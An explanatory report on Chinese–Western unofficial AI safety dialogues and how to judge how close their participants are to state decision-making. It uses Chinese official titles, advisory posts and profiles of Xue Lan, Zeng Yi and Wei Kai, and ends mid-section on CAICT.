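# Assessing how close AI dialogue participants are to state decision-making

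## AI dialogues, their participants and the places where states decide

Unofficial dialogues on AI safety are meetings where scientists, scholars and former officials, many of them from China and Western countries, discuss the dangers of AI without speaking for their governments. Common subjects are the loss of human control over advanced AI systems, AI in military decisions, and the help that AI could give to people who want to build biological weapons or break into computer networks. Participants cannot commit a state to anything, but they hope that officials will later use some of the ideas and that they can pass on what they learn to decision-makers at home. What a dialogue can achieve therefore depends partly on whom its participants can reach. Outsiders often guess at this from a participant's title or reputation, and both can mislead.

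### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort talks into tracks, with Track 1 meaning talks between officials who act for their governments. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) gives the usual definitions of the others: Track 1.5 dialogues bring together government officials and non-governmental experts, while Track 2 dialogues have only unofficial participants. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), officials attend Track 1.5 meetings in an unofficial capacity. An older example comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI): a US–China dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran from 2004 to 2019 and included think-tank experts, retired officials, and serving government and military officers. A current example is the China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue, which met for the third time in Beijing in August 2026. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade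 cooperation* (2026) lists Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks among the participants, and the Asia Society on the US side.

People use these labels more loosely than the definitions suggest. *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (Jones, 2015) describes Track 2 participants who range from people entirely outside official life, through private persons very close to their governments, to serving officials "acting in their private capacity". Some writers also use Track 1.5 for talks that private persons attend under something close to government instructions. The stricter usage keeps Track 2 for talks among private persons only. Readers can check that label against a list of names and posts, but it doesn't show how well connected those private persons are.

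*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government, on average, than their counterparts, because the Chinese government probably has more political influence over universities and companies than the US government has over American ones. The paper's example is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which develops advanced models, gets its money from the central and Beijing city governments, and has no obvious American equivalent. The difference affects how foreigners should interpret what a Chinese colleague says, and what that colleague can safely say. Soviet participants in the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings of scientists on nuclear arms, were also closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs. But the average is a poor guide to any one professor's ties. Guest and colleagues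 advised organisers to make sure that participants understand the limits of each other's influence, since trust suffers when an institution acts against the views its own member expressed in the dialogue.

Governments also benefit from this arrangement. In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), the former US official R. David Edelman said that unofficial talks let people explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". Officials can adopt part of an idea or drop it. He added that Track 2 can never claim more access than Track 1, and that it should contribute better ideas.

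### The main AI dialogues

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*. Their guest lists can be very different, as three of them show.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are mainly a scientists' forum. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023. Meetings in Beijing and Venice followed in 2024 and one in Shanghai in July 2025. The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide co-founded after the 2023 report with Guest and Aird, supports the series. Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, another participant, hold the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. A smaller number of participants are company people, such as the head of research at ByteDance, and governance experts,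 such as Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the former diplomat Fu Ying. Participants issue joint statements, and in Beijing they called for a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators.

IDAIS also shows that a dialogue can change track from one day to the next. In Beijing, the scientists met among themselves on the first day and presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second. In Shanghai, they again met officials after the technical sessions. Someone who signed the statement may not have attended such a meeting, and shaking hands with an official there is only slight contact.

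Security specialists attend the US-China Dialogue on AI and International Security, which the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua have run since October 2019. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes the two teams as national security technology experts who meet in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. Colin Kahl, who introduced the project at a public Brookings event (Brookings, 2025), is a Stanford professor and was under secretary of defense for policy under President Biden. More than 40 members of the two teams attended the fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026, and worked on the meaning of "loss of control", on sorting AI risks by severity, and on misuse by non-state actors (CISS, 2026). *Development, Application,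 and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts three reports on terminology, produced by the two sides, among the dialogue's results. CISS also held four China–Europe meetings with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in 2024 and 2025, which its *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026) covers.

Business has a much larger place in the digital economy dialogue between the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York nonprofit, and its Chinese partner, the China-U.S. Green Fund. The eighth round was held in Beijing in October 2025. The National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists all sixteen Chinese and eight American delegates, including the executive secretary of China's semiconductor industry association, a Peking University dean of integrated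 circuits, an insurance executive, a private-equity adviser and the Asia policy head of an American technology trade association. AI was one of several subjects. Among other things, the delegates recommended that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres, and that AI laboratories and safety experts hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control.

The delegates also agreed that Track 2 was often the only working venue for serious exchange on these issues. People who run Track 2 meetings have an interest in believing this, though there was indeed little official contact on AI in October 2025.

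Some people take part in more than one dialogue, so the twelve dialogues do not represent twelve separate groups, each with its own line to government. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, for example, sat on the Chinese delegation in October 2025 and is Edelman's counterpart in the Brookings talks. Participants' professions also matter, because a retired general and a machine-learning professor can both be well connected yet know entirely different officials. Xu and Sun observed in 2024 that foreign policy and military professionals made up most of the participants in Track 2 talks on AI, with few technical or industry people. IDAIS departs from that pattern.

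### Who decides on AI in China

Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* is the most useful public map of Chinese AI policy-making. Sheehan wrote it after the Chinese and US presidents agreed in May 2026 to open official talks on AI, and warns that turf wars in Beijing are very hard to follow from outside and that parts of the map are informed speculation.

Real political power in China lies with the Communist Party, which directs state bodies through reporting lines and through party committees inside them. At the top is the Politburo Standing Committee, a small leadership group under Xi Jinping. Below it are party commissions, groups of senior leaders who set the direction for a field such as cyberspace, science, the economy or foreign affairs. On the government side, the State Council, China's cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, has issued the major development plans, namely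 the national AI plan of 2017 and the "AI+" plan of 2025, which aims to spread AI through the economy. The ministries and agencies below it have written almost all of the regulations. More senior leaders give political direction and approval but rarely work on the detail.

| Body | What it controls on AI | Its line to the top |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Binding rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI; registration and testing of models before release | Serves as the office of the party's cyberspace commission, which Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs |
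| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Coordination of AI policy between ministries; the AI+ plan; computing and data infrastructure | Ties to Vice Premier He Lifeng, who used to run it, and to Ding Xuexiang and Li Qiang |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Scientific strategy, funding of major projects, advice on where AI is heading | Houses the office of the party's science and technology commission, which Ding Xuexiang chairs |
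| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | AI in industry; technical standards, testing and certification; joint signature on CAC rules | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing oversees it |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | International AI diplomacy, which its Department of Arms Control coordinates | Linked to the party's foreign affairs commission |

The CAC, which many people know as the internet censor, is the most important body to follow on the safety of advanced models. For most of the past five years, its staff worried mainly about political content produced by algorithms and chatbots. In roughly the last two years, they have also taken on other risks, including AI-enabled cyberattacks and psychological harm. Two organisations under the CAC, the standards committee TC260 and the cybersecurity coordinator CNCERT, published a risk framework in 2025 that covers loss of human control,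 and TC260 is now turning it into technical standards. Sheehan expects TC260's new working group on AI safety to become an important forum for such questions.

The NDRC's role is harder to see. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently asked this economic planning agency to coordinate AI policy across the government, but never announced it. Sheehan has heard that one of the agency's vice-chairs leads a cross-government working group, but could not confirm it. Since mid-2023, the published texts of key regulations have listed the NDRC second among the signatories. Sheehan was also told that CnAISDA, the network of Chinese institutions roughly equivalent to foreign AI safety institutes, comes under the NDRC.

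MOST was probably the lead author of the 2017 plan and now has little to do with domestic rules, though people there describe it as China's equivalent of the White House science office. MIIT does much of the technical work behind the CAC's regulations, often through subordinate institutes. Other ministries have narrower roles. Public Security handles law enforcement, Commerce handles export controls, and State Security, the foreign intelligence service, helps test models for cyber vulnerabilities.

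A lower-ranking participant can be more relevant to a particular decision than a senior one. A scholar who wants to change how China tests models before release might get further through an engineer on a TC260 working group than through a trade minister. MOST would be the better route for a message to the leadership about the long-run course of AI.

Sheehan also noticed that, across the system, the people best placed to engage with Americans often have no real power, while those with power often lack the experience or inclination to engage. The CAC is closely connected to Xi through Cai Qi, but it focuses mostly on domestic matters and, as far as Sheehan knows, has little experience discussing technical or regulatory issues with foreign officials. By contrast, the Ministry of Finance's vice minister Liao Min reportedly helped set up the 2026 talks with the US Treasury, but the ministry has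 little direct role in AI policy.

If Sheehan is right, speaking fluent English and attending every conference are weak evidence of power at home, though they are hardly evidence against it. He Lifeng, who has been the regular Chinese counterpart of the US Treasury secretary on economic issues, sits on the Politburo. Sheehan qualifies the observation with "often" and bases it on long acquaintance with the system rather than a count of people.

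### Who decides on AI in the United States

The American list of decision-makers is shorter and changes faster. In late 2026 it consists of President Trump and a small circle around him. On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", after the president's preferred name for AI. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) reported that it will coordinate the federal effort on AI and answer to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

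Bessent matters most for anything that concerns China. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the Treasury secretary sets out what Washington wants from the official AI dialogue with Beijing. It makes sense for a finance minister to do this, because the two governments held their September exchanges on AI during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy has a different task. One of its senior advisers spoke for the United States at a UN dialogue on AI governance, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes this as working-level participation.

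Much of the decision-making about AI safety happens outside government. Shortly before he announced the task force, Trump said that AI companies had signed a voluntary accord under which, according to ABC News, they would in effect police themselves. A Western scientist whose advice a company's chief executive listens to may therefore be closer to some decisions than one who knows a deputy assistant secretary, but this should not count as closeness to the state.

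### Position, access, influence and mandate

People use "well connected" to mean at least four different things. *Position* is a person's current formal post or appointment, and the body it belongs to. *Access* is the ability to get a message to a decision-maker on a given issue. *Influence* is a change in a decision or an official text that would not have happened without the person. *Mandate* is permission or instruction from a government to speak, to sound out the other side or to report back.

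Two invented cases show how position differs from access. Mr Zhao is deputy head of an MIIT division for factory robot standards, a position that would impress any conference organiser. But nobody asks him for a paper on whether advanced models should pass tests for loss of control, and his superiors would not forward one, so he has no access on that issue. Professor Shen retired six years ago and holds no appointment, but one of her former doctoral students is secretary to a vice premier and slips her two-page notes into the vice premier's evening reading. No public list of office-holders would reveal her access.

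Access makes influence possible but does not prove it. Suppose Professor Shen writes a note in favour of testing models before release, and a regulation requiring such tests appears half a year later. She had influence only if the regulation would have been different without her note. The drafters may have settled the point a year earlier, or twenty other people may have written the same thing.

Mandate is a separate matter. If a ministry asks Professor Shen to find out at a meeting in Singapore how Americans would take a certain proposal, she has a mandate for that meeting. If she goes on her own initiative and tells her former student about it afterwards, she has none, even though the same information reaches the same office. Foreigners in the room would find it hard to tell the two apart. *Chinese Civilian Foreign Policy Research Institutes*, a 2002 study by Glaser and Saunders in *The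 China Quarterly*, collects cases in which Chinese analysts used contacts with foreign scholars to convey a specific message. In 1999 and 2000, for instance, institute experts warned against the sale of Aegis destroyers to Taiwan. Such a warning can come from an instruction, a shared conviction or a sense of what is safe to say. The setting offers a clue. According to Glaser and Saunders, analysts are more likely to deliver policy messages in formal or high-level settings, especially when Chinese officials are present, and more likely to reveal their own thinking in private.

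*Closeness* is the overall judgment of a person's position, access and mandate. It excludes influence because influence is a result. A person can be very close to a decision-maker and fail to persuade them, or never try.

### Four sources of influence

In their study of Chinese foreign policy research institutes, Glaser and Saunders argued that an analyst needs both a pathway to policy makers and a reason for them to listen. They sorted the reasons into four sources of influence. They knew the institutes through contact with hundreds of analysts, officials and scholars, in Glaser's case since 1983.

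Positional influence comes from where an analyst works. The China Institute of Contemporary International Relations belonged to the Ministry of State Security and let its researchers read classified documents. It had the right to send papers to the offices of top leaders, and its reports regularly reached their desks regardless of who wrote them. This kind of influence tends to outlast individual analysts because it belongs to the institute.

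Expertise influence belongs to the person rather than the post. Li Bin, a nuclear physicist by training, directed arms control research at a government institute until 1999, then left and eventually moved to Tsinghua. Arms control officials kept consulting Li because they trusted Li's technical knowledge and judgment. Anyone who looked only at the change of post would have missed this influence.

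Glaser and Saunders write that personal influence is arguably the most important type of influence in the Chinese system and also the hardest to document. Wang Daohan was the first patron of Jiang Zemin, who later became China's president. Wang headed a nominally independent association for relations with Taiwan, and his tie to Jiang gave the association influence over Taiwan policy. A report that Wang endorsed carried more weight in Beijing than one he had not. Shared schools or home towns, and former students, can create similar but weaker ties.

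Experiential influence rests on a person's career and time abroad. Several analysts at the Foreign Ministry's research institute had begun as diplomats, which made their reports more credible and left them with friends in the ministry who could pass those reports on. Analysts who have lived in the United States gain credibility on American policy, but some colleagues trust them less for it. Both effects can apply to dialogue participants. A conversation with a senior American gives a Chinese scholar something to report at home, and citing an authoritative foreign source makes a paper more credible even when the information is of little use. Attending dialogues may therefore give participants some of the access that outsiders assume they already had.

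Glaser and Saunders list six pathways in rough order of importance: internal reports for leaders and officials (*neican*), small policy meetings, informal consultation, internal conferences, the media, and academic books and articles. To judge a particular analyst, they advise counting how many of the four sources and how many direct pathways the person has. Some analysts rely on a single source and only indirect pathways. Those with several sources and several direct pathways are more likely to reach policy makers and to be listened to.

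By this count, Professor Shen's access looks fragile. She has at most two sources, her expertise and her former student, and only one direct pathway, which she would lose if the student changed jobs. A scholar with a seat at a ministry's institute, a technical reputation and a few friends from an earlier diplomatic post could lose any one of these and still reach decision-makers.

The count is still a rough tool, since Glaser and Saunders acknowledge that the categories overlap. Jiang Zemin set up a study group on the US Congress in 1995, and the scholar Su Ge came to lead it because of his expertise, then gained political connections from the job. That could count as one source or two. Glaser and Saunders offer examples but did not test whether analysts who score well went on to change more decisions. They also described China under Jiang Zemin, before the party commissions took on much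 of their present role in technology policy. The four sources are still a good list of things to look for, but their relative importance may have changed.

### One issue, one date

Even a careful count goes wrong if it assumes a person has the same influence on every issue. Around 2000, many Chinese regarded the America specialists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences as "eagle huggers", too soft on the United States, which limited their influence on strategic questions. Yet in 1999 the Foreign Ministry asked senior analysts at the same institute whether Premier Zhu Rongji should go to Washington in November to try to conclude the talks on China's entry into the World Trade Organization. In AI, a person's influence can vary even more between issues, because different bodies handle model testing, industrial use, arms control and chip exports. A trusted adviser to MOST on the science of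 AI may have no standing with the CAC officials who write the testing rules.

Dates matter partly because political moods change. America specialists found China's leadership receptive before Jiang's 1997 summit with President Clinton, when both governments wanted a success. Many of them wrote cautiously after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

The other reason is that the work moves between offices. MOST led the early push for ethics reviews of sensitive science, including AI, but MIIT was in charge when the final regulation appeared in 2025. Xi used to chair the party's cyberspace commission, and Cai Qi chairs it now. Washington has changed more quickly. According to Sheehan, the Americans who met Chinese officials on AI in 2024 came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. In 2026 the Treasury secretary leads, and the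 task force that now coordinates federal AI policy did not exist before October. An American professor who could reach the right National Security Council director in 2024 had real access on AI talks with China. In December 2026, the same professor would need a contact in the Treasury or on Clayton's task force to have that access.

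## Checking official posts and advisory appointments in China

Position is the easiest of the three parts of closeness to check, because Chinese government bodies announce many appointments and universities list their professors' outside posts at length. Judging a post's significance is harder. A typical English biography lists a government office, a three-year advisory appointment and a lifetime honour in one sentence, and a newcomer cannot tell which of them brings contact with decision-makers.

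### Four checks, in order

Checking an official's post starts with the Chinese title, because English translations vary. At the NDRC, the economic planning agency, Sheehan calls the rank below the top both vice-chair and deputy director, while Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2023) uses "deputy head". All three translate *fu zhuren*, a title whose holder at the NDRC has about the rank of a vice minister. A small university office may also have a *fu zhuren*, so the title doesn't show a person's rank without the name of the body.

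Two titles are particularly easy to confuse in English. A state councillor is a senior member of the cabinet, listed between the vice-premiers and the ministers (State Council, 2014), while a counsellor of the State Council is an adviser. The Chinese terms look quite different, but a small spelling mistake in English can make a professor who advises the State Council appear to be a cabinet member.

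| Chinese title | Common English versions | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 国务委员 | State councillor | Senior member of the cabinet |
| 国务院参事 | Counsellor (or counselor) of the State Council | Adviser whom the premier appoints |
| 国家发展和改革委员会副主任 | Vice-chair, deputy director or deputy head of the NDRC | Serving official |
| 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会委员 | Member of the national "expert", "specialist" or "professional" committee on AI governance | Adviser to the science ministry |
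| 全国人大代表 | Deputy to the National People's Congress | Member of the national legislature |
| 全国政协委员 | Member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference | Member of a national advisory body |
| 院士 | Academician | Lifetime scholarly honour |

The next step is to identify the body and what it reports to. NPC Observer's *State Council Organizational Chart* (2023) gives the Chinese and English names of the bodies under the State Council, and puts the Counsellors' Office in the same list as the National Bureau of Statistics. It also marks state bodies whose work is done by a party department. For instance, the party's Central Propaganda Department does the work of the National Press and Publication Administration, so an official whose business card names that agency belongs to the propaganda system. Expert committees and university institutes are usually missing from such charts,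 so for those the researcher needs to find the announcement of the members and check who issued it.

The third check is whether the person still holds the post, and on what terms. Advisory appointments often have end dates. The Chongqing government's *重庆市人民政府关于聘任唐英瑜等同志为市政府参事的通知* (2025), a notice appointing four city counsellors, gives each their own end date, ranging from November 2027 to May 2029, and extends two other appointments to January 2028. Biographies rarely include such dates, and a title can stay on a web page for years after the appointment ends.

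The word *jianren* (兼任), "holds concurrently", marks a post that someone holds alongside a main job. Tsinghua University's *薛澜* (2022), a Chinese biography of the public policy scholar Xue Lan, uses it to introduce a dozen posts, from the leadership of research institutes to a seat on a UN committee. The main employer usually pays the person's salary and is the one whose permission they need before they travel or sign a statement.

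Honorary posts can look much like advisory ones. At a ceremony in August 2020, Premier Li Keqiang gave certificates to eleven new counsellors and to the China Central Institute for Culture and History's seven new researchers, according to the State Council's *Premier issues certificates to new counselors and researchers* (2020). The two groups regularly appear together in the news. But according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, the institute describes itself as an honorary body, and its purpose is to respect the old and esteem culture. Two of the four people who joined it in 2016 had become counsellors years earlier, so the same person may have held both titles at different times.

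The last check is when the body last met or published anything. Searching for its Chinese name with the current year usually turns up any meeting report, new list of members or document. The counsellors, for example, met Premier Li on 24 December 2021. Xinhua's *Premier calls for more contributions from counselors* (2021) lists the subjects as the economy, education, elderly care, medical care and housing. This shows that the counsellors were active and had access to the premier, but gives no evidence that they advise on AI. A lack of recent records is harder to interpret, because much Chinese advice never becomes public. A committee that has published nothing for several years may still send papers to its ministry, but its members' titles then need support from other evidence.

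### What each kind of post confers

Party and ministry posts are the strongest evidence of closeness to decision-making, because their holders can sign documents, delay them or send them to someone more senior. Some officials hold both a state post and a party post, and the party post may matter more. Yin Hejun, the minister of science and technology, also directs the office of the party's science and technology commission. The head of the Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control also has the title of coordinator for AI affairs. Most of the access that comes with such posts passes to the next holder.

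Rank is a poor guide to who writes the texts. The State Council (2014) assigns its Research Office to draft the government's annual work report and speeches for State Council leaders, and to help draft papers for major party conferences. A middle-ranking member of that office may have more say over a sentence on AI in the premier's work report than a famous professor who comments on the draft.

Chinese ministries have subordinate institutes whose staff do research, testing and technical drafting for them. These people seldom have grand titles, and foreigners tend to overlook them at conferences. Because they report to ministry officials who need their work, they can get a paper read more easily than most professors can, but they are also less free to say what they think in front of foreigners.

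State Council counsellors stand outside this hierarchy, and their contacts vary widely even though they hold the same title. Zhuang writes that Mao Zedong and Premier Zhou Enlai backed the creation of the counsellors' office in 1949 as an official channel for the views of experts who were not party members. The office still recruits such people. According to Peking University's *北大文科工作简报* (2020), two of the 2020 appointees were professors at the university, one from the Democratic League, a small party that accepts Communist leadership, and one with no party. Other counsellors come from the top of the bureaucracy. The six who joined in 2016 included a former deputy head of the NDRC and a former department head at the Research Office, both of whom presumably kept in touch with old colleagues.

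In the South China Morning Post's *Top Beijing think tank The Counsellor's Office reveals the secrets*, a representative named Wang says that the premier hires every counsellor and that the office's reports to the State Council present differing opinions without choosing one. The counsellors had heated debates with the Ministry of Finance before the government announced detailed rules for a tax cut. Counsellors therefore have a regular way to submit written advice and some freedom to disagree, but the Ministry of Finance still writes the tax rules.

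Regional rules suggest how these appointments work. The Inner Mongolia government's *内蒙古自治区人民政府参事工作暂行办法* (2019), which applies the national regulation on counsellors, sets the age of first appointment at 55 to 65 and requires counsellors to leave by 70. Under the same rules, counsellors should not normally sit in the National People's Congress or the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference while they serve. If a biography lists a counsellorship and one of those seats together, one of the two may well be out of date. National counsellors may have different age limits, so the regional rules can only indicate what to check.

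A seat on a ministry's expert committee means the ministry wants a person's advice in one field, usually for a fixed period. Peking University's *Two NSD Professors Enlisted for Healthcare Reform* (2019) reports that the State Council's group on health reform appointed two economists to its advisory committee until 2022, to advise on major plans and documents and evaluate the reform's progress. Members of such a committee see drafts that others don't. Many committees have vaguer duties, and a seat on one of those may be mainly a credential, with one or two meetings a year.

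The National People's Congress is formally the highest organ of state power, and its nearly 3,000 deputies meet in full once a year, but their vote rarely decides anything. The reorganisation of ministries in March 2023 is an example. Wenhui Bao's *十四届全国人大一次会议关于国务院机构改革方案的决定* (2023), which reprints the congress's decision, notes that the party's Central Committee had already adopted the overall plan. The deputies then approved the State Council's part of it on 10 March. A deputy can usefully submit proposals and meet officials from their home region and the ministries. Members of the Standing Committee, a much smaller group that works on bills between the annual sessions, are considerably more involved in shaping the text of laws.

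Members of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC) advise but do not legislate. The CPC Central Committee's 2022 regulations on political consultation (*中国共产党政治协商工作条例*) define this as consultation, under the party's leadership, with the smaller parties and representatives of different walks of life on major policies and important economic and social questions. Scientists and business people can raise a subject at the CPPCC and attract press coverage. In a comparison for the South China Morning Post, Wang called the Counsellors' Office more "elite" than the CPPCC.

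Academicians are elected members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The title is for life and brings great prestige, so ministries are likely to answer an academician's letters and like to have academicians on their committees. But the title alone confers no office or regular contact with officials. Andrew Yao, one of the founders of the IDAIS meetings, is an academician, but this doesn't show that he has access to senior leaders, since many academicians in fields such as chemistry and bridge engineering have never met a vice premier.

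How close a university leader is to the state depends heavily on the level of the post. The State Council appoints the president of Tsinghua, and when it named Li Luming in December 2023 it specified vice-ministerial rank. Presidents can also move straight into government. Huai Jinpeng, the former president of Beihang University, became a vice minister of industry and information technology in March 2015. Beijing Review's *Promoted Professors* (2015) describes him and several other academics as part of a trend. A dean is a much more local figure. According to Tsinghua University, its own council made the decision when Schwarzman College, which runs an international master's programme there, changed its dean some years ago.

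### Xue Lan

Xue Lan is now the dean of that college. He has signed two IDAIS statements and spoken abroad about the risks of advanced AI. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call him "an important external adviser to the powerful State Council". His Chinese title is *guowuyuan canshi*, counsellor of the State Council, so he is one of the advisers whom the premier appoints. He holds this role alongside a full career at Tsinghua, and is not a member of the cabinet or the State Council's staff.

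The date of Xue's appointment as a counsellor is harder to establish. He was not among the six counsellors who received certificates in 2016 or the eleven in August 2020. A biography from Tsinghua University (2022), dated 1 April, lists a panel on public administration degrees first among his state roles. The Schwarzman College biography, dated 31 October 2022, puts the counsellorship ahead of that panel. He most likely became a counsellor during 2022, or shortly before, and one page had not yet been updated. But universities also edit old pages without changing the date, so October 2022 is only a probable latest date for the appointment. The announcement of the appointment would settle the question.

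He still seems to hold the post, since a 2026 conference biography from the University of Hong Kong describes him as currently a counsellor. Organisers usually print what a speaker sends them, so this is reasonable evidence but not official. Comparing several biographies is useful because they can list different roles. Tsinghua University's *XUE Lan*, on the CISS website, omits the counsellorship but includes a seat on a national committee for strategic consultation, which the Schwarzman page does not list.

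Xue had access to a premier long before he was appointed a counsellor. On 17 January 2014, when he was dean of Tsinghua's school of public policy, he joined other scholars and business people at the Zhongnanhai leadership compound to comment on Premier Li Keqiang's draft government work report. Tsinghua University's *Premier LI Keqiang Consulted with Dean XUE Lan on Government Work* (2014) reports that he advised Li to strengthen social regulation, improve market conditions for innovation, and reform pay in fields such as education and medicine. His later appointment probably formalized an existing relationship. However, Li left office in 2023, and a counsellor's standing with one premier does not automatically carry over to the next.

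None of this concerned AI. Xue's more relevant post was chair of a national expert committee on AI governance that advises MOST, the science ministry. The committee is best known for its 2021 ethical norms for AI, which include a call to keep AI always under human control. Tsinghua listed Xue as chair in 2022. Singer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that he "was" the chair, which may mean only that he held the post when the norms came out. Anyone using the title as evidence of his current position should check a recent list of members.

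His UN appointment is clearer and is a different kind of post. According to Tsinghua University's *Xue Lan has been reappointed as a member of the UN Committee* (2025), he sits on the Committee of Experts on Public Administration until July 2029. He serves in his personal capacity, so he does not represent China there, and the seat does not add to his mandate.

By position alone, Xue ranks high among Chinese dialogue participants as a general adviser on public policy. He has a formal channel for written advice and has met a premier. The evidence that he has particular access to the people who write China's AI rules is weaker, and part of it depends on what has happened to the science ministry's committee.

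### How a title changes in value with its parent body

When the committee published its norms in 2021, MOST was one of the main bodies writing Chinese AI policy. Its expert committees had issued principles on ethics and governance that later texts drew on. A person who chaired one of those committees advised the office likely to write the next document.

The 2023 reorganisation changed this but kept the committee's name. The National People's Congress decision strengthened MOST's responsibilities for strategy, reform of the science system, coordination of resources, and policy and regulation, and left it in charge of basic research, national laboratories and major projects. Sheehan's map of the ministries shows that MOST then wrote fewer AI rules than before, although the decision alone could suggest it would write more. An official description of a ministry's duties is the right place to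 start, but its co-signatures on later regulations are better evidence of what it does.

Sheehan also compares the officials China sent to two international AI summits. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister at MOST and former AI scientist, went to the British summit in 2023, and Zhang Guoqing, the vice premier who oversees MIIT, the industry ministry, went to the Paris summit in 2025. This looks like further evidence of MOST's decline, though there are other explanations. The Paris summit put less emphasis on safety, and Chinese leaders believed the British had invited them at the last minute, whereas the French invited them early and at leader level.

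A seat on the AI governance committee is therefore weaker evidence of access to the people who write binding rules than it was in 2021. But MOST now advises the leadership on where science is going, through the party commission whose office it houses. If the ministry still consults the committee, its members could advise the leadership more directly than before on the long-run dangers of AI. It is very uncertain whether the ministry still does, and only recent activity by the committee would be evidence of it.

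A title can also become more relevant when the institution's role changes. Before ChatGPT, the NDRC had only a limited role in AI policy, mostly in computing infrastructure, so an adviser there would have had little to offer an AI dialogue. The same adviser became much more relevant once the NDRC began to coordinate AI policy, but biographies from 2022 and 2026 could describe the position in the same words.

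### Zeng Yi

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is well known abroad for warning that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. He has briefed the UN Security Council and served on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI. Singer and colleagues say that within China he sits on a "high-level body that helps shape China's AI governance policies".

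This is the same committee that Xue chaired. In Xue's profile, on the same page, Singer and colleagues call it an advisory body for MOST, and that plainer description is better for judging access. The committee's name has several English translations, so a reader who did not look up the Chinese could easily count it as two institutions. A Chinese article from March 2025 still identified Zeng as a member, so his seat appears to have outlasted the reorganisation. But it has the same weakness as Xue's position as chair, and an ordinary member normally has less say than the chair.

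Zeng also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models for safety. Singer and colleagues describe it as working like an AI safety institute for the city. Beijing has the status of a province, so the post can be a serious connection to a major government, though a municipal one. Foreigners may mistake the institute for a national agency because newspapers use "Beijing" to mean the central government. To judge the post properly, one would want to know which city department pays for the institute and whether any national regulator uses its test results.

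His UN work shows that he was an acceptable choice for an international panel. It gave him an audience of diplomats and perhaps something to report at home. But serving on a UN expert panel of this kind is poor evidence of a mandate.

In June 2024 Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". In September he gave a speech at the United Nations with a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", roughly comparable to other countries' AI safety institutes. Five months later CnAISDA, the national network of AI institutions, appeared under a Chinese name that translates literally to the name on the slide. Zeng evidently knew of the plan early and may have helped to shape it. But several groups were competing to become China's AI safety institute at the time, so he could also have been promoting one of their bids. The slide is better evidence that Zeng was involved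 in the discussion than that any official had listened to him.

All this comes from a single study by Singer and colleagues. It supports the cautious judgment that Zeng has a real advisory seat and a city-level post, both relevant to AI safety, but no publicly visible office that puts him in regular contact with the bodies that write binding national rules.

### Wei Kai and CAICT

Wei Kai, who is much less well known abroad than Zeng, works for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside MIIT. Wei is therefore an employee of the ministry system, while Xue and Zeng advise the government from a university and a research academy.

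*Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) used open sources to identify government-linked Chinese institutions that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes. It judged CAICT one of the most promising and recommended it especially for conversations about testing. CAICT has carried out third-party tests of AI systems since 2018. Its Fangsheng platform checks model outputs for gender bias, violence, offences against "public order and morality", "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations". The last two categories may reflect worry about losing control of AI. A CAICT paper on the governance of large models explicitly discusses loss of control, alongside sexist stereotypes and cyberattacks.

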